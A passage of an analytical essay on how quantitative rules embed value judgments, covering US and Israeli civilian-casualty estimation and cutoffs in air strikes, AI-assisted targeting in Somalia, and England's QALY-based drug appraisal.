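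The sudden jump usually pushes the estimate up. Suppose that 4 of the 40 people in the affected half of the block at night are within the inner half of the radius and 36 are outside it. Applying each factor to its own group would give 4 + 9, or 13 casualties, but the rule gives 40. A worksheet with more steps would match the danger more closely but take longer to fill in, and the Joint Chiefs wanted a procedure that was simple, repeatable and usable without a computer.

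Two smaller rules also tend to raise the estimate. Analysts measure the affected part of a building as a rectangle, ignoring the curve of the circle, which usually overstates the area. They also round the final total up to the next whole number. Rounding adds less than one casualty, which hardly matters next to 40, but it turns an estimate of 0.1 into 1. If the cutoff is zero, that is enough to send the decision to someone more senior.

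How many people live in a block of flats is a question of fact, but war can make the population figures too high or too low. If half the residents have fled, the night estimate of 10 should be 5, and if relatives from a bombed district have moved in and doubled the number, it should be 20. The analyst's images may not show either change. The Joint Chiefs ask for images less than 90 days old, or 180 if there is no sign of change. These limits balance the risk of missing new arrivals against the work of updating the images.

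The commander can reduce the harm by choosing when to attack. Under the 2015 version, an attack counts as "low" if the day, night or event figure is within the cutoff and forces attack only at that time. Suppose the block has a corner in the inner half and the cutoff is 20. The night figure of 40 is too high, but the day figure of 16 is within the cutoff, so the analyst writes "Day attack only" beside it.

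The formula gives an injury the same weight as a death, a value judgment that is easy to miss and that few people would make if asked directly. A casualty here is anyone injured or killed, and the worksheet adds the two together, so ten broken arms and ten deaths both appear as 10. A commander could ask for separate figures, but they can't be worked out from the formula alone.

### Who counts

Some of the largest effects on the estimate come from scope rules.

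The worksheet covers the buildings and outdoor areas around the target. It has a line for people inside the target building only if the analyst identifies them as human shields or the building is "dual-use", meaning that it serves both a military and a civilian purpose, as a power station or a broadcasting centre might. If commanders conclude that a former school now serves only the enemy's forces, it is no longer dual-use, and the worksheet leaves out any occupants not identified as human shields. A mistake at this stage could omit a whole family from the count even if the arithmetic is correct.

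The rule for dual-use buildings leans the opposite way, toward a higher civilian count. Under the 2009 version, the analyst treated everyone in the building as a civilian casualty, even if only a small part of it lay in the hazard area, unless intelligence staff had estimated how many people were inside. Presuming that the occupants are civilians when nobody knows who they are is a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

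The Joint Chiefs of Staff narrowed this rule in 2015, so that analysts count only the part of the building within the hazard radius. For example, a broadcasting centre of 60,000 square feet might hold 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day. The 2009 default counts the whole building and gives 240 casualties. If 30 per cent of the building is within the radius, the 2015 rule gives 72. The newer figure is probably the better prediction, since a small weapon at one end of a large building may not hurt anyone at the other. But the very high figures under the older rule would send more of these decisions to senior officials. Someone comparing the two figures without knowing about the rule change might conclude that attacks on such buildings had become much safer.

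Human shields are civilians whose presence at a target is meant to prevent an attack. The Joint Chiefs exclude volunteers from the casualty estimate because they consider them to be taking a direct part in hostilities, but include people whom the enemy forced to be there. If nobody knows whether the shields volunteered, the analyst counts them. A volunteer is just as likely to die as someone who was forced, so the exclusion is a legal and moral judgment about who keeps their protection. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs added people whom the enemy had tricked into being there to those they include.

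Analysts leave out passers-by, on foot or in vehicles, unless intelligence makes their presence predictable, as it might for a football match or rush-hour traffic. The Joint Chiefs' reason is that nobody can predict where such people will be. That is true of each individual, but the average number is often easy to estimate, so entering passers-by as zero is a choice. If 120 people an hour walk through the hazard area and each takes two minutes to cross it, about four are there at any moment. Counting them at the outdoor factor of 1.0 would add 4 to the estimate, as much as the lower daytime figure for the whole block of flats.

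### Mistakes and accidents

The analyst assumes that the weapon will work as designed and that the crew will deliver it as planned. The radius allows for ordinary inaccuracy, but not for a guidance failure. Suppose that one weapon in fifty goes badly astray and injures or kills 100 people in a crowded building. That would add an average of two casualties per strike. Although the failure rate is a matter of fact, leaving it out of the estimate is a choice about what the commander should see.

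In 2015 the Joint Chiefs also excluded secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden weapons store, from the casualty estimate because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. They told commanders to keep the extra risk in mind. Because this risk has no number, it's hard to know how heavily a commander would weigh it against the estimate.

The 2009 version of the Joint Chiefs' method handled toxic sites near a target better than the 2015 version. It required analysts to estimate the casualties if the weapon missed and hit a toxic site, such as a chemical plant. They reported this figure in a separate note instead of adding it to the main estimate, so a commander could see both the likely harm and the unlikely disaster. Under the 2015 version, if the analyst can keep the planned weapon's effects away from the plant, the calculation is optional and a warning box on the graphic is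 enough.

The most serious omission is probably the chance that the target has been misidentified. According to operational feedback cited in both versions, misidentification causes most incidents of collateral damage. Confirming the target is the first step of level 1, and the assessment stops if nobody can do it. After that, the calculation treats the identification as certain. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a supposed command post is really a house with eight people in it, the average harm rises by up to 0.4 casualties, but the estimate stays the same and omits the 5 per cent chance, which the commander would most need to know about.

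The figure also tends to leave out later harm. Power lines that serve civilians are on the list of things to avoid. If planners can't avoid damaging one, and no other civilian object is affected, the result is "level 5 low". The formula counts people inside the hazard area, so it would not count a patient who dies because a distant hospital loses electricity.

### Which settings raise the estimate

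The table sorts the main settings into facts, value judgments and mixtures of the two.

| Setting | Kind | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People per 1,000 sq ft | Fact | Up or down, depending on the error |
| 10 per cent limit on the chance of serious injury | Value | Down for people just outside the line, up for those just inside |
| Allowance for 90 per cent of misses | Mixture | Up, compared with no allowance |
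| Nearest or weakest building | Mixture | Up if the analyst uses the weakest |
| Full casualty factor if any part of a building is in the inner half | Mixture | Up |
| Everyone in a dual-use building presumed civilian | Mixture | Up |
| Voluntary human shields left out | Value | Down |
| Unknown passers-by left out | Mixture | Down |
| Weapon malfunction left out | Mixture | Down |
| Final total rounded up | Value | Up, by less than one |
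| Injuries and deaths added together | Value | None on the total, but it hides how serious the harm is |

Some of the labels are debatable. Whoever chose to round up preferred to overstate the harm slightly. One could call the choice a convenience, since nobody can injure a tenth of a person, but rounding to the nearest whole number would be just as convenient.

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs called the methodology's output a "conservative characterization" of the risk. That is fair when the analyst knows about the civilians, the target is correctly identified, and the weapon works. Nearly all the cautious settings apply to that case. The settings that lower the estimate concern people nobody has spotted and events nobody planned. Adding a margin for known civilians does little to make up for those settings, since a street with no known residents gets an estimate of zero however generous the rounding.

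This also explains why the figure is hard to interpret. It is neither an average nor a worst case, because several rules deliberately overstate the harm and the worst cases are missing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2009 that nobody should ever portray it as an expected "casualty count". In 2015 they changed "expected" to "precise". Read literally, the new warning is weaker, because it would allow an analyst to present the figure as a rough forecast of the dead and injured.

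Both versions still describe the casualty cutoff as the "primary decision aid" at level 5. A strike estimated to cause 15 civilian casualties may pass, while one estimated to cause 16 goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision. This rule uses the estimate as a count, regardless of how analysts describe it.

### Comparing estimates with actual harm

Comparing the estimates with the results of strikes would show how accurate they are. Defense Daily reported an apparent lack of such checks by the United States, and said that this had reduced confidence in the use of a casualty cutoff. It quoted Larry Lewis, a researcher who has studied civilian harm in US operations, who rejected the view that collecting statistics on the method's performance was impractical and said they were needed because of "differences we observe between predicted and actual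 collateral damage outcomes".

The Pentagon says the process is rigorous and that staff routinely update it with analysis of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. The 2015 revision offers some support for this, since the Joint Chiefs said it included lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against Islamic State. But improving the tables after studying individual strikes is different from checking whether strikes estimated to cause 10 casualties cause about 10 on average. Even with excellent data on blast effects, a method could be badly wrong about how many people are at home.

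Defense Daily quoted the argument that better calibration would give commanders more freedom to act if the method overestimates casualties in some situations, and could also correct any underestimates. It is therefore a little surprising that checks on the method's accuracy are controversial. They are certainly difficult, because somebody has to establish how many people were hurt, often in places that US forces can't visit. If investigators miss casualties, a method that underestimates harm will look accurate.

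A single average could also mislead. Suppose that 200 strikes each had an estimate of 10 casualties, but 180 of them hurt nobody, and the other 20 hit the wrong building and injured or killed 30 people each. The total would be 600 casualties, or 3 per strike, and someone might propose cutting the casualty factors by two thirds. That would bring the estimates close to the average but do nothing to prevent the mistakes that caused all the harm. Investigators would need to separate strikes on correctly identified targets from mistakes, and then report both the casualties to expect if the identification is right and the chance that it is wrong.

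Even then, the data would settle only some of the settings. Good records could show whether the factor for people in the outer half of the radius should be 0.1 or 0.4, or how many passers-by a typical strike hurts. The military would still have to judge whether a volunteer shield should count, and whether a 10 per cent chance of serious injury is an acceptable risk to impose on someone who lives next door.

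## How many expected civilian deaths a commander may accept

The law of war sets no maximum number of expected civilian deaths. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If they still expect some harm, they must judge whether it is excessive and not attack if it is. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but both accept that proportionality binds them.

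Deciding whether expected civilian harm is "excessive" means weighing it against the expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Ten expected civilian casualties might be excessive if the target is one rifleman and acceptable if it is a rocket battery firing on a city. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol concedes that commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgement". Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

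The law judges a strike by the civilian deaths the commander expected, and the actual toll can be far higher. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

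### What the cutoff changes

The casualty cutoff determines only who must approve a strike. The block of flats from the previous section had a night estimate of 10 casualties. If the cutoff is 5, the strike is classed as "high" and needs approval from someone more senior. If headquarters raises the cutoff to 20, the same strike is classed as "low".

The table applies four cutoffs to all four estimates for the block.

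| Casualty estimate | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff 5 | Cutoff 15 | Cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (day, outer half only) | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 10 (night, outer half only) | High | High | Low | Low |
| 16 (day, corner in inner half) | High | High | High | Low |
| 40 (night, corner in inner half) | High | High | High | High |

The same cutoff is stricter if it counts casualties, which include the injured, than if it counts only deaths. The US worksheet adds the injured to the dead, yet Defense Daily describes the cutoff as a number of people killed. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that a strike in Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, had killed five civilians and injured 25, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If planners had expected exactly that result, the strike would have been below a cutoff of 20 deaths but above a cutoff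 of 20 casualties, which would have sent the decision to a higher authority. Comparing two armies' reported cutoffs means little unless we know which each army counts.

### From Mullah Omar to 2018

Before 2001, US commanders had no fixed limit on expected civilian deaths and weighed civilian harm case by case. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who ran a drone operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily how that changed. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car in Kandahar. A general wanted to fire, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away.

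A few months later Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten gave the example of a cutoff of 6 with four people near the target, in which case the general could go ahead whatever the lawyers thought. The earlier argument had been about who Omar's companions were. With a cutoff of 6, nobody would have needed to settle that question to determine who could approve the strike.

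For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30 expected civilian deaths. In the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the limit varied with the target and how built-up the area was. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander. For most targets it stayed at zero during much of the Obama administration, until the United States relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Such a scale is close to a set of weights, because it ranks targets by how many casualties an officer may risk for each without seeking approval.

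The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither "effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises PAX, a Dutch civilian protection group, thought the cutoff served little purpose because nobody checked the estimates against actual deaths. When he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, the population figures came from old censuses. That is a serious criticism of the estimate, but abolishing the cutoff doesn't address it, because a commander who weighs an unreliable estimate without a cutoff is still relying on it.

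David Deptula, a retired general, objected to setting the cutoff at zero. Zero is stricter than the law, which allows a commander to attack even when civilian deaths are certain, provided they aren't excessive. He also argued that such caution prolongs a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. If he is right about the delay, the worksheet has another gap, because it counts the people a bomb may hurt but not those the enemy will hurt if the bomb doesn't fall. Deptula didn't estimate how many that would be, and without an estimate his argument could justify almost any cutoff.

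Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, defended the cutoff on expected civilian deaths. He said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs lead to less harm, because officers understand a cutoff of 1 or 5 as a message from senior commanders. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cutoff because it forced planners to discuss what harm they would accept before a campaign began.

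### Whether a number replaces judgment

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey treats the cutoff as an example of "quantification logics", the habit of translating complex legal and ethical judgments into thresholds and models. (She dates the cutoff's introduction to 2011, but the Joint Chiefs were already using it in their 2009 instruction.) She argues that a number anchors judgment, meaning that people who have seen a figure tend to stay close to it. The duty to minimise harm applies equally below and above the cutoff. But if the cutoff is 15 and the estimate is 12, the commander may feel that the strike has passed, and never ask whether 12 is too many for this target or whether a smaller bomb would bring it down to 3.

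Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, answers that the cutoff only determines which decisions go to a higher level of command, not whether a strike is lawful. A strike can be disproportionate below the cutoff or lawful above it. His account matches the written procedure.

But a rule written to set who makes a decision can also affect what they decide. Gersten's account supports Dorsey on this point. He says Central Command wanted numbers so that a commander could tell the lawyers the matter was closed. He thought this was misguided because he believed commanders should make the proportionality judgment themselves, a reason close to Dorsey's.

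Gersten's account also raises doubts about whether referring decisions to a superior achieved much. When he needed a cutoff of 14 or 15, he would call Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command. He recalled Austin telling him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". Perhaps the referral was a formality, or perhaps Gersten called only when he had a strong case and dropped the weaker ones, in which case the cutoff screened out some strikes even though Austin never refused.

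Anchoring can also favour civilians. If officers tend to accept a number of deaths close to whatever figure they are given, a cutoff of zero should bring that number closer to zero, which is roughly what Woods claimed had happened. Dorsey's argument is therefore strongest against high cutoffs. To extend it to low ones, she has to show that commanders would have been at least as careful without a number.

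Researchers could test part of this with military records. If Corn is right about how officers use the cutoff, the records should show that they rejected a fair number of strikes below it because the expected harm was excessive for the target. If officers almost never do this, the cutoff has become the proportionality test in practice. The United States has not published the figures needed to check.

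### The limit of 20 in Gaza

In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on the afternoon of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk the lives of up to five, and only rarely ten or more.

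Before the war, a strike on a Gaza building with ten civilians inside would have needed permission that was rarely given. After the order, a mid-ranking officer could approve it. The order also applied the higher limit to thousands of low-ranking fighters and to lesser sites that Israel had not made a priority in earlier wars.

A limit on each strike does not limit the total. According to Kingsley and colleagues, a further order on 8 October allowed all strikes together to endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. That would allow 25 strikes a day at the limit of 20 civilians each. The military removed the daily cap two days later, and after that the total depended on how many targets intelligence officers could find.

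From November 2023 Israel tightened some of the rules. For example, it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when they attacked low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. This reduced the number from 20 to 10, so an attack on the building with ten civilians inside would still be within the limit.

The Israeli military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It said the war was hardly comparable with others, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, fighters hiding among civilians, and the tunnels under Gaza. Those facts affect how much military advantage a strike brings and how hard it is to avoid harming civilians. They could justify a higher limit for some targets, but they don't explain why a limit of 20 was right for so many different targets.

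### Estimating who is at home from phone signals

A limit of 20 protects people only if officers know roughly how many are in the building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Israel usually estimated this. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each a few city blocks in size. An automatic system measured phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector and compared it with the level before the war. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

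people in building = prewar residents × (phone use now / phone use before the war)

If a building had ten residents and phone use in the sector has halved, the estimate is five.

The prewar figures were doubtful too. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake, and its population numbers matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people had not been born when that census was taken. Phone use can also fall because the electricity fails. If half the residents have stayed but half of those have no power, the system reports that a quarter remain.

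The treatment of people without phones is harder to assess. The model compares current phone use with earlier use, so it undercounts the people who remain if those without phones are less likely to leave. For example, a sector might have 100 people, of whom 80 have phones and 20, mostly elderly or disabled, do not. If 60 of the phone owners leave and only 5 of the others do, phone use falls to a quarter of its earlier level and the model estimates that 25 people remain, when 35 do. Small children don't carry phones either, but that alone need not bias the estimate, because families that leave take their children along.

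Even an accurate count of the people in a sector can produce the wrong number for every building in it. Suppose four blocks each had 40 residents before the war and a quarter of the residents remain. The model assigns 10 people to each block. But people tend to gather in wartime, so all 40 who remain may be sheltering in one block. Under a limit of 20 expected civilian deaths per strike, an officer could approve strikes on all four blocks, even though one strike would endanger 40 people and the others none.

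### The legal dispute over statistical estimates

Someone who can learn nothing more about the four blocks has good reason to expect 10 people in each. The legal standard is based on expected harm, and an average is one reasonable way to estimate it. The legal dispute is mostly about whether the Israeli military could have learned more.

Just Security argues that Israel could have checked who was inside a home before bombing it, because Gaza is only about 25 miles long, drones watch it around the clock, and Israel can put almost any building under surveillance within minutes. Officers typically didn't check. If checking was feasible, relying only on an estimate of civilian harm breached the duty to take precautions, however low or high the estimate was. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia concluded in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence.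 An Israeli government commission raised a similar concern about a 2002 strike that killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders. It found that the attack might not have gone ahead if officials had put proper resources into examining the expected harm.

The Israeli military has not publicly addressed the legality of the method. Just Security expects it to argue that better information may have been unavailable in the first weeks, that a statistical estimate is better than none, and that Hamas's use of human shields made precautions harder. The treaty requires "all" feasible precautions. The Israeli and American definitions of the duty omit the word "all", but the Red Cross considers the treaty's stricter standard binding even on states that have not joined it. Just Security accepts that these arguments may hold for some strikes, perhaps many, but says they cannot justify a general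 practice, because planners have to consider feasibility before each attack.

That seems the better view, at least for strikes on homes where there was time to look, but it is less convincing for a fleeting target. Surveillance also has limits, because a drone can more easily show who enters and leaves a building than how many people are in its basement.

The law is less clear on whether militaries must check the results of a strike afterwards. Just Security reports that officers rarely tried to count the civilians a strike had killed, so they could not tell whether the model worked, even though Israeli and American officers had warned that it was inaccurate. No treaty expressly requires such reviews, but Just Security derives a requirement from the duty of constant care. Its practical argument is strong, since officers can count the dead without the time pressure they face before a strike.

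Statistical estimates can be more accurate than conventional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Spies had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed it was 245. Just Security uses this example to argue that statistical estimates could help protect civilians if armies combined them with surveillance and corrected them after strikes. However, the tank estimate was of a national total and could not have shown whether there was a tank in a particular building.

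### Maven and the strikes in Somalia

Software can also raise the number of strikes to which a limit applies. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and to combine such data for faster targeting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

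In December 2017, Maven reached Somalia, where the United States was fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's figures for the two years on either side.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

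Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If the minimum of 0.39 deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes in which monitors recorded civilians killed or injured also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

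These figures can't show what Maven contributed, because the rules changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, which is close to a cutoff of zero expected civilian deaths. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Either looser rules or software that finds more targets and makes mistakes could alone produce more strikes and more deaths per strike.

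Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be fairer, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Data on the software's accuracy are also inconclusive. The first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, according to a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. However, Maven's developers had first trained them on footage from Somalia, so they may have been more accurate there. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. The figures give no firm evidence that it increased harm either.

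### US practice up to late 2026

In 2022, after dropping the cutoff, the Pentagon began a broader programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them in more depth. Garlasco had already described this kind of work as the cutoff's replacement. Planners could in principle use it to catch mistakes that no cutoff can, such as a misidentified building.

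The second Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that it also lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. Central Command's civilian protection team shrank from ten people to one. Letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes has much the same effect as raising a cutoff, since fewer decisions reach senior officials. Outsiders can easily understand and criticise a cutoff that rises from 5 to 20, but they cannot tell how much more risk civilians bear after an unpublished change in who may approve strikes.

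The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A week later, the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026) quoted US defence secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that US forces had "no stupid rules of engagement" there. No civilian casualty cutoff for the campaign has become public.

On the first day, a missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, killing 123 children and dozens of other people (Responsible Statecraft, *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd*, 2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although an internal review reportedly found that the missile was American. An international fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school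 strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the strike to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. A cutoff would probably not have saved the school. If planners believed the building was military, they would not have counted the people inside on the worksheet, so even a cutoff of zero would not have sent the strike to anyone more senior because of them.

By April the Human Rights Activists News Agency had documented 1,701 civilian deaths from air strikes in the Iran war. Common Dreams' *Vance Says US 'Never Targets Civilians'* (2026) reported that 77 per cent of US attacks in the first 40 days harmed civilians or damaged civilian infrastructure. That share may be too high, because monitors are more likely to hear of an attack that hurts someone than of one that hits an isolated radar. The strikes resumed on a large scale at the start of September. AlaaElDin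 and Singh's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026) reported that, according to Iranian officials, one night of strikes killed 18 people, four of them at a wedding.

In August, the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. That total excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Three strikes in Yemen account for all 153 deaths: 80 at the port of Ras Isa, 68 at a detention centre and five in Sanaa. Airwars had counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the Yemen campaign.

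The published toll doesn't show whether the 80 deaths were a monumental mistake, as the head of Airwars called them. Most of the dead were port workers, whose presence planners could have foreseen. If planners estimated 5 deaths, the intelligence or the method was badly wrong. If they estimated 80, somebody decided that destroying the port was worth about that many lives. An overseer would respond very differently to these two cases, but can't tell which one occurred without seeing the estimate and the name of whoever approved it.

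The records needed for such checks are getting scarcer. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm records while cutting protection staff and developing an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the protection programme and that the government might restore part of it. The United States had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Africa Command, which runs the strikes, stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

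## Quality-adjusted life years and the price England puts on them

The US casualty worksheet gives an injury the same weight as a death. A health service cannot do that, because it has to choose between treatments such as a drug that gives cancer patients six more months and one that spares people years of migraine. Health economists compare the two with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies years of life by a score for health. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0, so two years at a score of 0.5 make one QALY.

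In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS). Analysts estimate the costs and the QALYs with the new drug and with current care, and then calculate

cost per QALY gained = extra cost / extra QALYs

A drug that costs £24,000 more than current care and gives each patient 0.8 more QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY gained. NICE's committees compare that figure with a cutoff range, which was £20,000 to £30,000 for two decades and has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026. Under the old range, according to *NICE Methods Changes* (Dawoud, Raad and colleagues, 2026), committees normally accepted a drug that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000 they also considered matters such as how uncertain the evidence was, and above £30,000 they did not regard the drug as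 cost-effective.

The health scores are weights, because they fix how much relief from pain is worth a month of life. The cutoff also works as a weight, because it fixes how much NHS money a QALY is worth. Scope rules determine whose health counts. NICE allows analysts to count the health of unpaid carers when a drug affects it substantially. According to NICE, however, a review of its decisions up to 2022 found that only 4 per cent of standard appraisals did so. Standard appraisals therefore usually leave out benefits to carers, such as better sleep.

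### From a questionnaire to a score

NICE prefers health scores from a questionnaire called EQ-5D. Its five questions cover mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work and housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers to each question, giving 243 combinations, while the newer EQ-5D-5L offers five, giving 3,125. A formula called a value set turns each combination into a score.

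The old UK value set, which the economist Paul Dolan published in 1997, shows how this works. Take a patient who has some problems walking and moderate pain, but no other problems. The score starts at 1 and loses 0.081 because the patient has any problem at all, 0.069 for walking and 0.123 for pain:

1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.123 = 0.727

If the pain becomes extreme, the deduction for pain rises to 0.386. The formula also subtracts 0.269 because at least one answer is at the worst level, and the score falls to 0.195.

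The formula subtracts that 0.269 only once, however many answers are at the worst level. For this patient, a drug that brings extreme pain down to moderate adds 0.532 QALYs a year. For someone who also can't wash or dress, the same relief adds only 0.263, because the extra deduction stays. About half the value of the pain relief therefore depends on whether the patient has another extreme problem, which a committee would not learn from the final cost per QALY alone.

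### Trading years of life for health

The deductions come from interviews in which people compare imaginary lives. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method, which economists call time trade-off. The interviewer describes a state of health and asks someone to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. If the person settles on seven years, the state scores 0.7.

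Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in the worst states. For them, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years, and asks how many years of full health would be as good as the whole twenty. If the answer is *x*, the score is

(*x* − 10) / 10

An answer of six years means that the ten bad years cancel out four good ones, so the state scores −0.4. An answer of zero gives −1. Respondents can't go lower because they have no years left to give up, so analysts need a statistical correction for those who might have.

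The new UK value set, described in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026), is based on interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023, nearly all by video call. Each person valued ten states. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model supplied the scores for the other 3,023. The model adds up a separate deduction for each answer, so it can't account for the possibility that pain and depression together might be worse than the sum of the two. The researchers said that testing every such combination would take an unmanageable number of states, and that they knew of no evidence that it was needed.

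These are the preferences of the general public, not of patients specifically, although the sample included people with health problems. One reason to use them is that the public pays for the NHS. But each person answers a question about their own life, and NICE uses the answers to divide money between people. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research institute partly funded by industry, points out that these are different questions. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that many respondents put better quality of life ahead of longer life when researchers ask how the health service should spend its money on people near the end of life.

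Interview technique can also change the scores a great deal. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) presented an earlier value set for the five-answer questionnaire, based on 996 people in England. About 5 per cent of its states scored below zero, meaning worse than being dead, compared with over a third in the old UK set, and its lowest score was −0.285. NICE decided not to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. Among other things, the answers bunched at easy values such as 1, 0.5 and 0, and some people gave worse states higher scores. The researchers disputed parts of the criticism. The lowest score in the new set is −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the 1990s set.

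### New scores for the same patients

The new value set appeared in the journal Value in Health in May 2026 (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026), and NICE adopted it for adult appraisals on 27 August. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied it to questionnaires that 7,169 people had filled in for a 2017 health survey. The same answers gave an average score of 0.833 under NICE's previous method and 0.891 under the new one.

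If every score had risen by the same amount, drugs that only improve quality of life would be unaffected, because their benefit is the difference between two scores. But low scores rose more than high ones, so the gaps between them shrank. Suppose that an illness scored 0.5 on the old set and scores 0.6 on the new one, while a milder form of it went from 0.8 to 0.85. One drug costs £15,000 and gives patients an extra year with the illness. Another costs £7,500 and gives them a year of the milder form instead. (These scores and prices are invented.)

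| | QALYs gained, old set | Cost per QALY, old set | QALYs gained, new set | Cost per QALY, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that extends life | 0.5 | £30,000 | 0.6 | £25,000 |
| Drug that improves health | 0.3 | £25,000 | 0.25 | £30,000 |

The two drugs swap places, though they work exactly as well as before.

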